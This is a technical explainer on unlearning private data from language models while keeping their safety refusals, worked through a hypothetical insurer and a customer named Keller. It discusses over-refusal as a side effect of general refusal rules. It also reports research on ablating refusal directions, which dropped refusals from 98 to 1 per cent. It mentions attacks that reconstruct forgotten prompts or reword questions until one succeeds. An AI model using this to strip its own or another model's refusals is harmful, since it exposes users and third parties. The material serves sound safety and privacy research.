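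For these reasons the company also needs to generate replies and count the refusals. Software can search for typical phrases, as in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026), whose list includes "I'm sorry" and "I do not know". A simple phrase list could count "I'm sorry for the delay, she lives at 14 Mill Lane" as a refusal. It also doesn't distinguish a model that lacks the address from one that declines to discuss Keller. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* instead uses a second language model as a judge, with separate scores for refusing properly and for leaking the true answer. That suits Keller's case better, because a single reply can both refuse and leak the address. People should still check a sample of the judge's decisions.

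### What 128 prompts can establish

Sweeney discards any possible edit whose refusal preference rate is below 99 per cent. This rate is the share of test requests for which the model favours the refusing answer. If the insurance company applied that threshold to 128 requests, an edit would pass with one failure (99.2 per cent) but not with two (98.4 per cent).

Passing would not establish that the model refuses 99 per cent of all such requests. A model that fails on 2 per cent of them has about a 27 per cent chance of producing at most one failure in 128. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If the true failure rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the result cannot rule out at 95 per cent confidence:

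upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 128 requests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.3 per cent. One failure raises it to about 3.7 per cent. To rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent, the company would need 299 requests without a failure, and to rule out one above 0.1 per cent, 2,995.

Dividing a test set by subject makes the result for each subject less certain. If the company spreads 128 requests over seven subjects, each gets about 18, and a perfect score on 18 leaves an upper bound of 15 per cent on the failure rate. A perfect score on 20 questions about Keller lowers that bound only to 14 per cent.

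The test in *Unlearning That Lasts* used ten wordings of each of 400 questions. About 12 per cent of the questions drew a refusal in at least one wording, compared with the roughly 30 per cent expected if refusals had occurred independently at the overall rate. Because refusals clustered on particular questions, the 4,000 answers are weaker evidence than answers to 4,000 different questions would be. The bounds also assume that the test requests resemble the ones the model will receive. They do not apply to an attacker who keeps rewording a question until one version works.

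### Where facts and refusals sit in a model

The company could edit with more confidence if facts and refusals occupied separate parts of the model. The main evidence on this concerns post-training, which turns a base model (a general text predictor) into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared models before and after post-training.

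One study located facts by giving a model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". It then reran the false statement, replacing the activations at one layer and word position with those from the true statement. If the model's answer moved from "false" towards "true", the activations at that layer and position carried some of the relevant knowledge. Repeating this for every layer and position produced a map. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher on every dataset, including one drawn from the post-training data.

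Post-training somewhat changed how the model represented the facts. Activations copied from the base model into the post-trained one almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training preserves the old representations and adds new ones.

Post-training changed refusals more. The researchers define a model's refusal direction as the difference between its average activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones. The post-trained Llama model refused 98 per cent of harmful test requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its activations cut that to 1 per cent, but removing the base model's cut it only to 95 per cent.

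Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, cite this contrast to argue that removing knowledge and removing behaviour need different methods. Their experiments fit the argument. Their method for removing dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 per cent, while a method they designed for toxic language reduced it by 6 to 24 per cent.

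The finding makes it more plausible that Keller's address stayed largely in place while the safety phase taught the model to refuse. It does not show that an engineer can remove the address and keep the refusal. Du and colleagues studied general facts about cities, numbers and translations, most of which their base models had already learned, while Keller's address was added in a short round of fine-tuning. Their maps also show which layers and word positions matter, but not which weights, so we can't tell from them whether the address and the refusal share weights.

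Different kinds of refusal are only partly separate from one another. Joad and colleagues found a different direction for each of their 11 kinds, along with a core of internal features that many kinds share. When they removed the direction for safety refusals, the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests in the categories unrelated to safety, such as questions too vague to answer. Mushtaq and colleagues found that, in the Mistral model, the internal representation of safety overlapped with those of all the other areas they studied, and removing safety refusals weakened refusals in all of them. An edit could therefore damage refusals about customers through the shared core, which a general test would probably detect, or through features specific to those refusals, which it might not. None of the 11 kinds was built around named individuals, so it is unclear which is more likely.

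### The name left in the refusals

Because the safety examples name Keller, an edited model that matched θ_AS perfectly would still respond differently to her name. A stranger could ask about Ana Keller and several people who have never been customers. If the assistant replies "I can't discuss Ana Keller" but says it has "no information" about the others, the stranger can guess that she is or was a customer. For a confidential project, a refusal specific to its name may reveal most of the secret. Refusal closure cannot detect this problem because θ_AS, which defines a score of 1, has it too.

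*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* shows that the concern is realistic by describing an attack that reconstructed questions about an entity a model had been trained to forget. Dropping the named refusals would not hide every sign of a deletion. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) could distinguish unlearned models from the originals with over 90 per cent accuracy, even from answers on unrelated subjects. But their classifier detects that someone has edited the model, which reveals much less than a customer's name would.

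Decoys can weaken the signal. Sweeney includes them in his safety phase alongside the real entities. If the insurer's refusal examples named 1,000 customers and 9,000 other people, and the model refused only about those 10,000, a refusal would mean a 10 per cent chance that the person was a customer. Invented names would not give this protection, because a stranger asking about a real neighbour already knows that the neighbour exists. The insurer would therefore have to name thousands of real people unconnected with it in its training data, which is hard to justify as a privacy measure.

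The best argument for including the person's name in a refusal is that it helps the model keep answering questions about everyone else. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refuse*, tested this on 466 well-known people whom a Llama 3 model had memorised in detail. They trained it to answer questions about a tenth of them with either "I don't know" or a refusal that included the person's name. In one comparison, the named refusal reduced accuracy on the protected people by 94 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for "I don't know", but the model kept 64 per cent of its original accuracy on the remaining people, compared with 52 per cent.

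That advantage matters for an assistant that should discuss most public figures and stay silent about a few. It matters much less to the insurer, which doesn't want its public assistant to disclose any customer's details. The company could instead train the assistant to decline to give or guess any private person's address, health or policy details, whether or not the name is familiar. The training examples could use invented names, so Keller's would not need to appear. This general refusal would serve all the purposes that remain after deletion, including protection against stray copies, partial deletion and invented answers.

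A general rule can cause over-refusal. The assistant might decline to name the company's chief executive, or refuse to help a customer write a letter about her own surgery. The harmless test set should include requests like these. The model may also apply the rule more reliably to names like those in its training examples than to unusual ones.

For the insurer, the general refusal is the better choice, and the company should ideally make it before the safety phase. After that phase, θ_AMS contains refusals tied to Keller's name, and preserving them also preserves the special treatment of her name. To remove them, the company would have to replace the named examples and run the safety phase again from θ_A, or train the shipped model further and test whether her name still gets special treatment. Either way, the standard θ_AS should become the model that the new safety examples would produce.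 The company can then ask identical questions about Keller, current customers and people who have never been customers, and compare how often the model refuses and how it words the refusals.

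## Choosing between outside storage, retraining, filtering and editing

Once the insurance company knows which facts must go and which refusals must stay, it can choose a method. The surest way to make facts deletable is never to train the model on them, but this only helps with models the company hasn't built yet. If a model has already learned the facts, it is usually best to go back to a checkpoint saved before it was trained on them. Editing the shipped model's weights is the last choice, because it gives the weakest assurance that the facts are gone and may weaken the refusals.

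### Keeping facts outside the weights

The company can keep Keller's file in a database instead of training the assistant to memorise it. When a claims handler asks about her, software finds the relevant records and adds them to the model's context, the text it reads before answering. With no memory phase, the company runs the safety phase directly on θ_A and gets θ_AS. Deleting a file later changes no weights, so it can't damage the model's refusals. The public version of the assistant can run without access to the database.

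Deleting the database row may still leave copies, because the assistant's replies can repeat what it read. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot they live in Paris. After the user deletes that message, later replies still reveal the city. In Microsoft's Copilot, a fact the user had removed from saved memories came back because it was still in the chat history.

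Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, records which earlier messages were in the model's context when it wrote each reply. These links form a provenance graph. To delete a message m, the system follows the links forward and deletes everything it reaches:

Dep(m) = {m} together with Dep(m′) for every reply m′ that had m in its context

Suppose the assistant drafts a letter from Keller's file, then uses it and several other letters to summarise open back-surgery claims. A manager asks about costs, and the assistant answers from the summary. Deleting the file would also delete the letter, the summary and the answer. Ohrimenko suggests regenerating such summaries from the sources that remain.

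This rule can delete far too much. Chatbots commonly keep the latest exchange in context, so every reply depends on the one before it. Deleting one message would then mean deleting the rest of the conversation. DeLLM avoids this by retrieving at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity in meaning to the user's question.

Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on two small OpenAI models and compared it with those models without memory and with ordinary conversation memory. In one test, users shared facts about invented people and then asked the system to remove one. The other test used longer facts about invented authors. The table shows the percentage of questions about the deleted facts that each system still answered correctly, as judged by a language model.

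| System | People, GPT-4.1 nano | People, GPT-5 nano | Authors, GPT-4.1 nano | Authors, GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1 | 1.7 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Ordinary memory | 96 | 98.5 | 70 | 95 |
| DeLLM | 2.5 | 2.5 | 27.5 | 37.5 |

A model with no memory guesses about a third of the author questions correctly, so DeLLM's scores on those questions are close to what complete deletion would give. Its accuracy on the remaining facts did not fall. Deleting every message similar to the request worked much less well. On a smaller set of invented people, using this method to match DeLLM's deletion rate cut accuracy on the remaining facts from 100 to 25.8 per cent.

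Even before anyone deletes anything, DeLLM is less accurate than models that see the whole conversation. On a set of existing conversations, it answered 79 and 69 per cent of questions correctly, against 84 and 76 per cent for those models. It also doesn't link one user's messages to another's. If two claims handlers separately type notes about Keller's surgery, deleting one note leaves the other, so the insurer would also have to search by name and policy number.

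The company should check that its memory software deletes records, because some products mark an outdated record as invalid but keep it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems for AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions. Each of their nine scenarios paired a revoked record, usually a policy that allowed something harmful, with a replacement that forbade it. They ran nine models under six conditions, one of which had no defence.

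The detailed results are more mixed than the abstract's statement that no system enforces revocation by default. When the researchers entered the records in each system's own format, cognee and langmem deleted the old policy, mem0 withheld it, and Graphiti returned it. Zep, the fifth system, did not allow this kind of entry. When the researchers instead supplied ordinary text explaining that the policy had changed, no system was reliable. Cognee, langmem and mem0 never recorded the revocation. Graphiti recorded it in four of nine scenarios and Zep in six, but Zep did not pass this information on to the application.

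Shen and colleagues measured the consequences using Graphiti and a version of mem0 with its default filter switched off. Both returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it above its replacement. Agents then took the harmful action in 43.1 per cent of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts lowered this only to 37.2 per cent, but removing marked records before the model read them lowered it to zero.

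These were mostly company policies rather than personal facts, but the same lesson applies to Keller's file. The insurer should erase the record itself, since a marked record is still in the database and one wrong setting can bring it back. It should also restrict who can retrieve a file, which is safer than relying on an instruction in the prompt to protect files the model can read. When the prompt explicitly forbade the harmful action, agents still took it in 12.9 per cent of trials.

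### Separate adapters and training shards

A database suits addresses and policy numbers, but it is less suited to patterns a model might learn across thousands of claims, such as which documents are usually missing. If the company wants to train on customer records to capture those patterns, it can arrange the training so that each record affects only a small part of the system.

The best-known arrangement is SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Bourtoule and colleagues set it out as follows:

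1. Divide the records into shards, with each record in exactly one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and never exchange updates between the models.
3. Within a shard, add the records slice by slice, and save the model before adding each new slice.
4. To answer a question, put it to all the models and combine their answers.
5. To delete a record, remove it from its slice, load the model saved before that slice, and retrain only that model from there.

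Suppose the insurer has 10,000 customers in ten shards of ten slices each, and Keller is in the seventh slice of the fourth shard. If training makes one pass over all the slices so far each time a slice is added, a full shard takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 slice-passes. Deleting Keller's data means repeating the training from the seventh slice onward, which takes 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 = 34 slice-passes, or about 6 per cent of the original training across all ten shards.

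Sharding saves less retraining when many people request deletion at once, as *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out. Twenty requests from randomly chosen customers would affect nearly nine of the ten shards on average. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) describes ways to reduce the retraining when the operator can predict who will ask. For example, the insurer could use the last slices for customers whose policies are about to expire.

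SISA was designed for classification, where the models can vote on a label. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) had to devise other ways of combining answers for most of its tasks. Language models could average their probabilities for the next word, but that works badly for individual facts. If the model trained on Keller's shard gives her address a probability of 90 per cent and the other nine give it 0.1 per cent, the average is about 9 per cent. The company would also have to run ten models for every word. Accuracy can also fall, since each model sees less data. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that on complex tasks SISA has to be combined with other techniques, such as starting from an already trained model.

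Adapters reduce the computation that sharded training needs, because all the shards can share one frozen base model. *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP* (2022) similarly adapted SISA to language tasks. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) trains different LoRA layers on successive slices of data. To delete a record from the third slice, the operator switches off the layers trained on that slice and later ones, and keeps the earlier layers, which the record never influenced.

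*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes models designed from the start to separate information by source. They have shared neurons and a pool of "sinks", neurons that activate only for particular sources. Information specific to a source tends to collect in its sinks, and the operator unlearns the source by disabling them. The researchers treated each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles as a separate source, and the resulting models matched a standard one on general language benchmarks. An insurer that has already fine-tuned an ordinary model can't add this design to it.

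A shared safety phase breaks the isolation in all these designs. Suppose the company trains ten customer adapters separately, attaches them all and then trains the refusals once. The safety corrections then depend partly on Keller's record, and retraining her adapter without that record leaves those corrections in place. In the layer-by-layer design, the safety phase would be the last slice, so an exact deletion from any earlier slice would also switch off the refusals.

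The company could give each shard its own safety phase and repeat only the affected one, but it would have to train and test the refusals ten times at the start. It would be simpler to train the refusals on θ_A first, freeze the resulting model, θ_AS, and then add the customer adapters. Removing the adapters would restore θ_AS exactly. However, training on customer files could weaken the refusals while the adapters are attached, so the public should use the version without them.

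### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Keller's demand came after the safety phase, but the company can run that phase again from θ_A. If she had made the demand earlier, the remedy would have been nearly the same, since the company could have dropped θ_AM and trained the refusals on θ_A. Rerunning the phase produces θ_AS itself, so nobody has to estimate how close an edited model comes to the standard.

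This removes every customer's facts. To keep the other customers' facts in the weights, the company must repeat the memory phase without Keller's file, then run the safety phase, and do both again when the next customer leaves. Moving the other files to a database avoids this repeated training.

How long this takes depends on the length of the safety phase. Sweeney built θ_AS this way in every trial as a standard for comparison. Training, editing and testing together took about 10 minutes per trial on a model with half a billion weights and 30 to 60 minutes on models with 1 to 1.5 billion. Those trials used small adapters and synthetic data, so a commercial safety phase could take far longer. Sweeney's editing method also needs one extra safety run, so editing doesn't necessarily save training time.

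To repeat the phase at all, the company needs θ_A, the safety examples, and the training code and settings. To reproduce the particular θ_AS that the original run would have produced, it also needs a detailed training trace:

- the order of the examples and how the software grouped them into batches;
- the random seeds;
- the learning rate at each step, and the points at which the weights changed;
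- the optimiser's state at the start of the phase;
- the software versions, type of processor and number format.

The optimiser's state matters because common optimisers keep running averages of past gradients. If the original safety phase carried those averages over from the memory phase, reusing them would bring back some of Keller's influence. The company should start the averages from zero, as Sweeney did, or from values saved with θ_A.

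*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows that training can be replayed exactly from a sufficiently detailed trace. The system logged 32 bytes for each small batch and kept a separate, ordered list of the examples. To delete examples, it replayed the training from an earlier checkpoint, replacing each deleted example with a dummy that had no effect on the loss. When a random 5 per cent of the examples were deleted, the replay of a 2.8-billion-weight model matched a separate reference run in every stored value. The experiments ran on single processors with fixed software, and the method works only if the trace was recorded during the original training.

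The company can delete the data without an exact replay. A safety run from θ_A with new random seeds also contains nothing from the memory phase, although its refusals may differ slightly and need testing again. The trace lets the company show an auditor exactly what it ran.

A replay can also remove Keller's examples alone from the memory phase, but it has to start before the first of them. If n examples are scattered at random through the phase, the first appears on average 1/(n + 1) of the way through. With nine examples, about 90 per cent of the phase has to be repeated. Abdullah X likewise reports that large, scattered deletions can force an almost complete replay.

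Before rerunning the safety phase, the company should search the safety examples for the deleted facts. Some training methods show the model both a good answer and a bad one to avoid. If the bad answer contains "14 Mill Lane", the model will learn the address again during the rerun. The company can use the same run to replace the refusals that name Keller with the general refusal about private people.

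### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

A company that has lost θ_A, or that received only a finished model from a supplier, can't go back to it. It could instead make the model unlearn the facts and then use distillation, which trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher".

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, give a reason for the extra step. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model until its outputs almost perfectly matched those of the English-only model. When they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned Korean much faster. A student trained from random weights to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. An edited assistant could therefore answer every question as θ_AS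 would and still hold Keller's address in a form that a little training could recover.

Their method, UNDO, first applies an ordinary unlearning technique. It then damages a copy of the model by shrinking its weights and adding random noise:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × noise

Here α sets how much of the old model the method destroys, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and β sets the noise strength. Finally, the damaged copy learns from the unlearned model until it recovers at least 95 per cent of that model's performance on the material to keep, or until the training data runs out. More damage made the deleted material harder to relearn but took more training to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, while using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute.

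That result comes from models with about 100 million weights. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with roughly 2 billion, UNDO made hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 4.88 per cent. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off on that model. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too briefly, on text equal to only 0.015 per cent of the original training data. They also targeted broad abilities, such as Korean or multiplication, so the results may not hold for a single address.

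The company would have to train the student to refuse, because damaging the weights also damages refusals, and the student may recover only behavior that appears in the distillation text. That text should include harmful requests and questions about customers, together with the teacher's replies. The company must also check that the teacher still refuses after unlearning, since the student will copy any damage the unlearning caused. The main UNDO results measure language, arithmetic and general knowledge, so they give little evidence of how well refusals survive.

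### Filtering the output

A filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after the chatbot falsely described him as a convicted criminal. Another was David Mayer, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

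A filter can be in place within hours and doesn't change the model's refusals, but the address stays in the weights. A filter for "14 Mill Lane" may miss "number fourteen, Mill Ln" or an address spelled backwards. Blocking Keller's name catches more, but it also blocks everyone who shares the name and can reveal that she is a customer, as a refusal that names her can.

Shen and colleagues tested an output filter that blocked agents' actions rather than their words. The filter reduced harmful actions from 43.1 to 18.1 per cent but did not eliminate them, even though the researchers had given it the text of the revoked policies. The insurer should use a filter only as a stopgap while it prepares a replacement model.

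### Editing the shipped model

Editing makes the most sense when the company can't rerun the safety phase. If it has only the finished model, it can use gradient-based unlearning, which trains the model away from the deleted facts but can weaken its refusals. If it also has θ_A and θ_AM but has lost the safety examples, it can try memory subtraction. Adding a process sidecar requires those examples and another safety run, so a company that can do that could usually produce θ_AS instead.

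An edit might still be worthwhile if the shipped model has gone through later training that would be expensive to repeat. After an edit, the company would have to show by testing that the facts are gone, whereas after a rerun it can say that the new model never learned them.

### The insurer's decision

The insurer still has θ_A and the safety examples, so it should rerun the safety phase in March. One run removes Keller's data, the repair manual and the reinsurer's formula from the model, in time for both her deadline and the reinsurer's. Staff can look up the formula in the database until then. The rerun doesn't use θ_AM or Δ_M, so the company doesn't need to keep either for the repair.

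| Option | Cost to the insurer | Strength of deletion | Effect on refusals | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside storage | A database, access controls and a record of derived replies | Complete if all copies and derived replies go; does nothing for θ_AMS | None on the weights | Use for all remaining customer files |
| Separate adapters or shards | Several training runs and more complicated testing | Complete only if no later phase trains on them together | Depends on when the safety phase runs | Not needed, because a database handles individual facts better |
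| Safety phase rerun from θ_A | One safety phase and a full set of tests | Complete for everything in the memory phase | The model learns them afresh, without Keller's name | Do this in March |
| Unlearning, then distillation | Potentially most of the cost of training from scratch | Stronger than unlearning alone, but unproven for single facts | The distillation text must include them | Consider only if θ_A is lost |
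| Output filter | Small | None | Unchanged, but the filter may block harmless answers | Use until the new model is ready |
| Editing θ_AMS | From a short training run to a full safety phase | Uncertain without demanding tests | May weaken them | Use only if a rerun is impossible |

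## Why common unlearning methods can weaken refusals

If the insurance company can't rerun the safety phase, it can train the shipped model further to make it forget Keller's file. Researchers commonly use three methods for this. Gradient ascent makes the private answers less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does the same, but its updates weaken as the answers become less likely. Representation misdirection (RMU) disrupts the activations that the private text produces. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) describes two known problems with such methods. Strong forgetting can damage the model's other abilities, and the model may suppress a fact that it still holds. Lost refusals are an example of the first problem.

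All three methods usually minimise a sum of two terms:

total loss = a × forget loss + b × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model loses the facts in the forget set. The retain loss rises if the model changes its behaviour on the retain set, which in practice is a sample of what the model should keep. The retain loss protects a behaviour with no examples in that sample only indirectly, to the extent that the behaviour depends on the same weights as the examples.

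### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. On the forget set, gradient ascent reverses the sign:

w_new = w_old + η × (slope of the loss on Keller's record)

Each step makes "14 Mill Lane" a slightly less likely answer. The steps are meant to undo the training on her record, but they start from the shipped model's weights. The safety phase changed those weights after the model trained on her record, so the steps don't exactly reverse the original updates.

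Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. A model gives every possible next token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. Gradient ascent lowers the private token's score with a gradient of size 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The gradient's size is 0.1 when p is 0.9, and 0.99 when p is 0.01. Ordinary training slows down as the model learns, but gradient ascent pushes hardest on facts the model has already stopped giving.

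Gradient ascent can ruin a model if it runs too long, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call "catastrophic collapse" in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on invented biographies of 200 authors, then tried to remove some of them. When they removed 1 per cent of the authors, the model came closest to matching a retrained one at the sixth step, and the match then worsened drastically. This happened with and without a retain term. Models that had gone too far repeated words or wrote gibberish. Stopping early helps, but the right moment varied between cases with no clear pattern.

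### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues designed NPO to slow this collapse. It compares the probability of the private answer with its probability in a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning. With r for the ratio of the new probability to the old one, the loss is

NPO loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, except that each example has a weight of

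W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so W is 1 and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, W shrinks and the example has less influence. W shrinks faster when β is larger. If the answer has become a thousand times less likely, W is 0.002 when β is 1, but still 0.67 when β is 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple classification model, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. However, language models are usually trained with optimisers that rescale each step to a roughly constant size. With such an optimiser, NPO's shrinking weight on the forget term probably helps mainly by giving the retain term a larger share of the step.

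The experiments on invented authors agreed with the theory. When the researchers removed 10 per cent of the authors, only NPO with a retain term kept most of the model's usefulness while making its answers statistically hard to distinguish from a retrained model's. Giving the retain term more weight also improved forgetting up to a point, perhaps because it preserved the form of an answer while the forget term changed the facts. Too much weight made forgetting worse.

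The researchers also tried training the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the authors whose facts were to be deleted. Those models began giving the same answer to commonsense questions, which for the insurer would mean refusing harmless requests. The researchers' measure of usefulness covered general abilities and real-world knowledge, but not whether the model still refused harmful requests.

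### Representation misdirection

RMU changes the activations instead of directly lowering the probability of an answer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the approach for removing hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. An early version pushed activations in the direction that separates a prompt calling the model a novice from one calling it an expert. The usual version, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, uses a random direction u, which the engineer picks once and keeps fixed. With h for the activations at one chosen layer, the loss is

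RMU loss = average of ‖h_new(forget text) − c × u‖² + α × average of ‖h_new(retain text) − h_old(retain text)‖²

The first term pushes the activations on Keller's record towards a meaningless vector of length c, so later layers no longer receive the information needed to produce her address. The second term keeps the activations on other text unchanged. The engineer needs to update only the chosen layer and the two before it.

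RMU-style training can remove knowledge very effectively. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied a variant of it to Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight model. The model's accuracy on four-choice questions about hazardous subjects fell from 54.4 to 25.6 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 58.4 to 55.9.

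The choice of target direction matters for refusals because a refusal direction, as described earlier, is a pattern in the activations that makes a model refuse. Dang and colleagues show that when the target direction has a meaning, the model's behaviour shifts to match. Steering a Mistral model's activations towards a "truthfulness" direction during unlearning raised its scores on a test of truthful answers by an average of 12.7 points, and removing that direction lowered them by 5.6 points. They report similar control over refusals.

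A random direction is unlikely to resemble the refusal direction. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, their formula gives at least a 98.8 per cent chance that the overlap is below 0.05, on a scale where 1 means identical. Even so, the usual RMU target replaces the activations, so if training fully succeeded on Keller's text, it would also remove most of the refusal signal that the text had triggered. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises existing methods of this kind for disturbing activations without regard to the features they carry. Dang and colleagues tested a variant that adds the random vector to the original activations, which would leave the refusal signal in place under the noise.

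The original retain set gives refusals little protection because it consists of Wikipedia articles. *The WMDP Benchmark* used these instead of texts on neighbouring subjects, because those texts risked teaching the model the deleted material again. Adding refusals about Keller to the retain set would create another conflict, because the forget term would push the activations on her name towards noise while the retain term would penalise changes to them.

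### The curvature argument

Sweeney offers a mathematical reason why forgetting can damage refusals. Let L_S be the safety loss, which is low when the model refuses as the safety phase taught it to. If an unlearning step moves the weights a distance s in a direction d, then for small s

change in L_S ≈ s × (slope of L_S along d) + ½ × s² × (curvature of L_S along d)

The curvature measures how quickly the slope changes. It is positive where the loss bends upwards, as at the bottom of a valley.

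Safety training lowers L_S until the slope is close to zero, so the first-order term is small, but the second-order term can still be large. If the slope is −0.001, the curvature is 4 and the step has length 0.1, the first-order term lowers the safety loss by 0.0001 and the second-order term raises it by 0.02. Stepping in the opposite direction would also raise the loss by about 0.02, because s² is positive either way.

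A retain term for safety also acts through the slope of the safety loss. That slope is almost zero at the start of unlearning, so the term barely constrains the weights until they have moved and the safety loss has begun to rise. The term then pushes the weights back, while gradient ascent keeps pushing them away. The weights may settle where the two balance, some distance from where the safety phase left them.

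Sweeney acknowledges that the argument predicts the direction of the damage but not its size. The approximation holds only for small changes to the weights, and a real edit can make much larger ones. The argument also requires positive curvature along the direction of forgetting. Sweeney measured the curvature of the safety loss in eight trials, and only three had positive curvature in every direction he examined. He started from the safety-only model and examined directions used by his own editing method, so the measurements don't settle whether the condition holds for gradient ascent.

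Under this formula, any edit that moves the weights in a direction of positive curvature raises the safety loss, whether or not it uses gradient ascent. The formula alone therefore cannot explain why one method does more harm than another.

### Sweeney's experiment

Sweeney's main experiment used three small instruction-following models: Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and Llama-3.2 with 1 billion. He trained only LoRA adapters of rank 8 and ran 20 trials on each model. Every trial went through the following steps:

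1. Train the model on public-skill examples to get θ_A.
2. Train it on 64 canaries, or made-up secrets, to get θ_AM. Each canary was a random string in the pattern AAA-1234-AAA-1234, paired with a project's identifier.
3. Train it to refuse questions about those projects and some decoy projects, to get the shipped model θ_AMS.
4. Repeat the same safety phase from θ_A to get the safety-only model θ_AS.
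5. Edit θ_AMS, then use held-out prompts to test whether the model's scores still separate each secret from 31 decoys, and how its preference for refusing has changed.

He measured the last of these by refusal closure, on which the shipped model scores 0 and the safety-only model scores 1.

For gradient ascent, Sweeney made one pass over the canaries with the loss

total loss = −a × L_forget + b × L_skill + c × L_safety

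where the minus sign turns descent into ascent. This objective already included a retain term for safety. The default weights were 1.0 for forgetting, 0.3 for skills and 0.5 for safety, and he also tried five other combinations. The secrets became harder to extract, but refusal closure fell far below zero in every setting.

| Model and data | Runs of gradient ascent | Refusal closure |
|---|---|---|
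| Qwen 0.5B, random strings | 6 combinations of weights | −15 to −33 |
| Qwen 1.5B, random strings | 6 combinations of weights | −33 to −55 |
| Qwen 1.5B, random strings | 5 trials with default weights | mean −43.4, median −47.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, records resembling personal profiles | 5 trials | mean −146.8 |
| Qwen 9B, random strings | 1 trial | −38.7 |

The profile-like records, which are closest to Keller's file, gave the worst result. However, without the raw margins, it is unclear how much of this comes from a small gap between the two reference models.

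In the five-trial comparison of methods on the 1.5-billion-weight model, NPO's mean closure was −1.33, against −43.4 for gradient ascent. With the invented margins used earlier, 2.0 for the shipped model and 2.5 for the safety-only model, NPO would leave a margin of about 1.3, and the refusing answer would still be nearly four times as likely as the complying one. Gradient ascent would leave a margin of about −19.7. But Sweeney doesn't report how detectable the secrets were after NPO, so some of its advantage may come from forgetting less.

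RMU's closure was near zero, and the secrets were still easy to detect. RMU changed the model too little to show whether an effective version would preserve refusals. The settings may explain this. Sweeney describes a constant of 1,200 as the weight on the forget loss, but in the original method the constant with the same symbol, α, multiplies the retain loss. If his code followed the original, the retain term would have far outweighed the forget term.

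### What the baselines can support

Gradient ascent reduced closure, which means the refusing answer lost more log-probability than the complying one. This is surprising because when ascent lowers the score of a private answer's first token, it raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. If a refusal is the most likely reply to a question about a project, this direct effect should favour the refusal. The damage therefore probably came through weights that the facts and refusals share, or from a wider collapse of the model.

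A collapsed model does not necessarily comply with requests. If it produces gibberish, both prepared answers may be extremely unlikely, and the margin between them is a poor guide to what a user would see. We have to read the edited model's generated replies to tell whether it gave out information or stopped making sense.

The choice of examples in the retain set may also explain much of the damage. Its safety examples were general refusals, while closure measured refusals tied to particular projects. Raising the safety weight from 0.5 to 2.0 in one of the combinations left closure far from zero, so more weight on general refusals was not enough. Sweeney did not test a retain set that included refusals tied to particular entities, but Mushtaq and colleagues give some reason to expect that it would help. When they removed a model's refusals about one subject, its behaviour on some other subjects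 also suffered, and adding retain examples from those subjects largely restored it.

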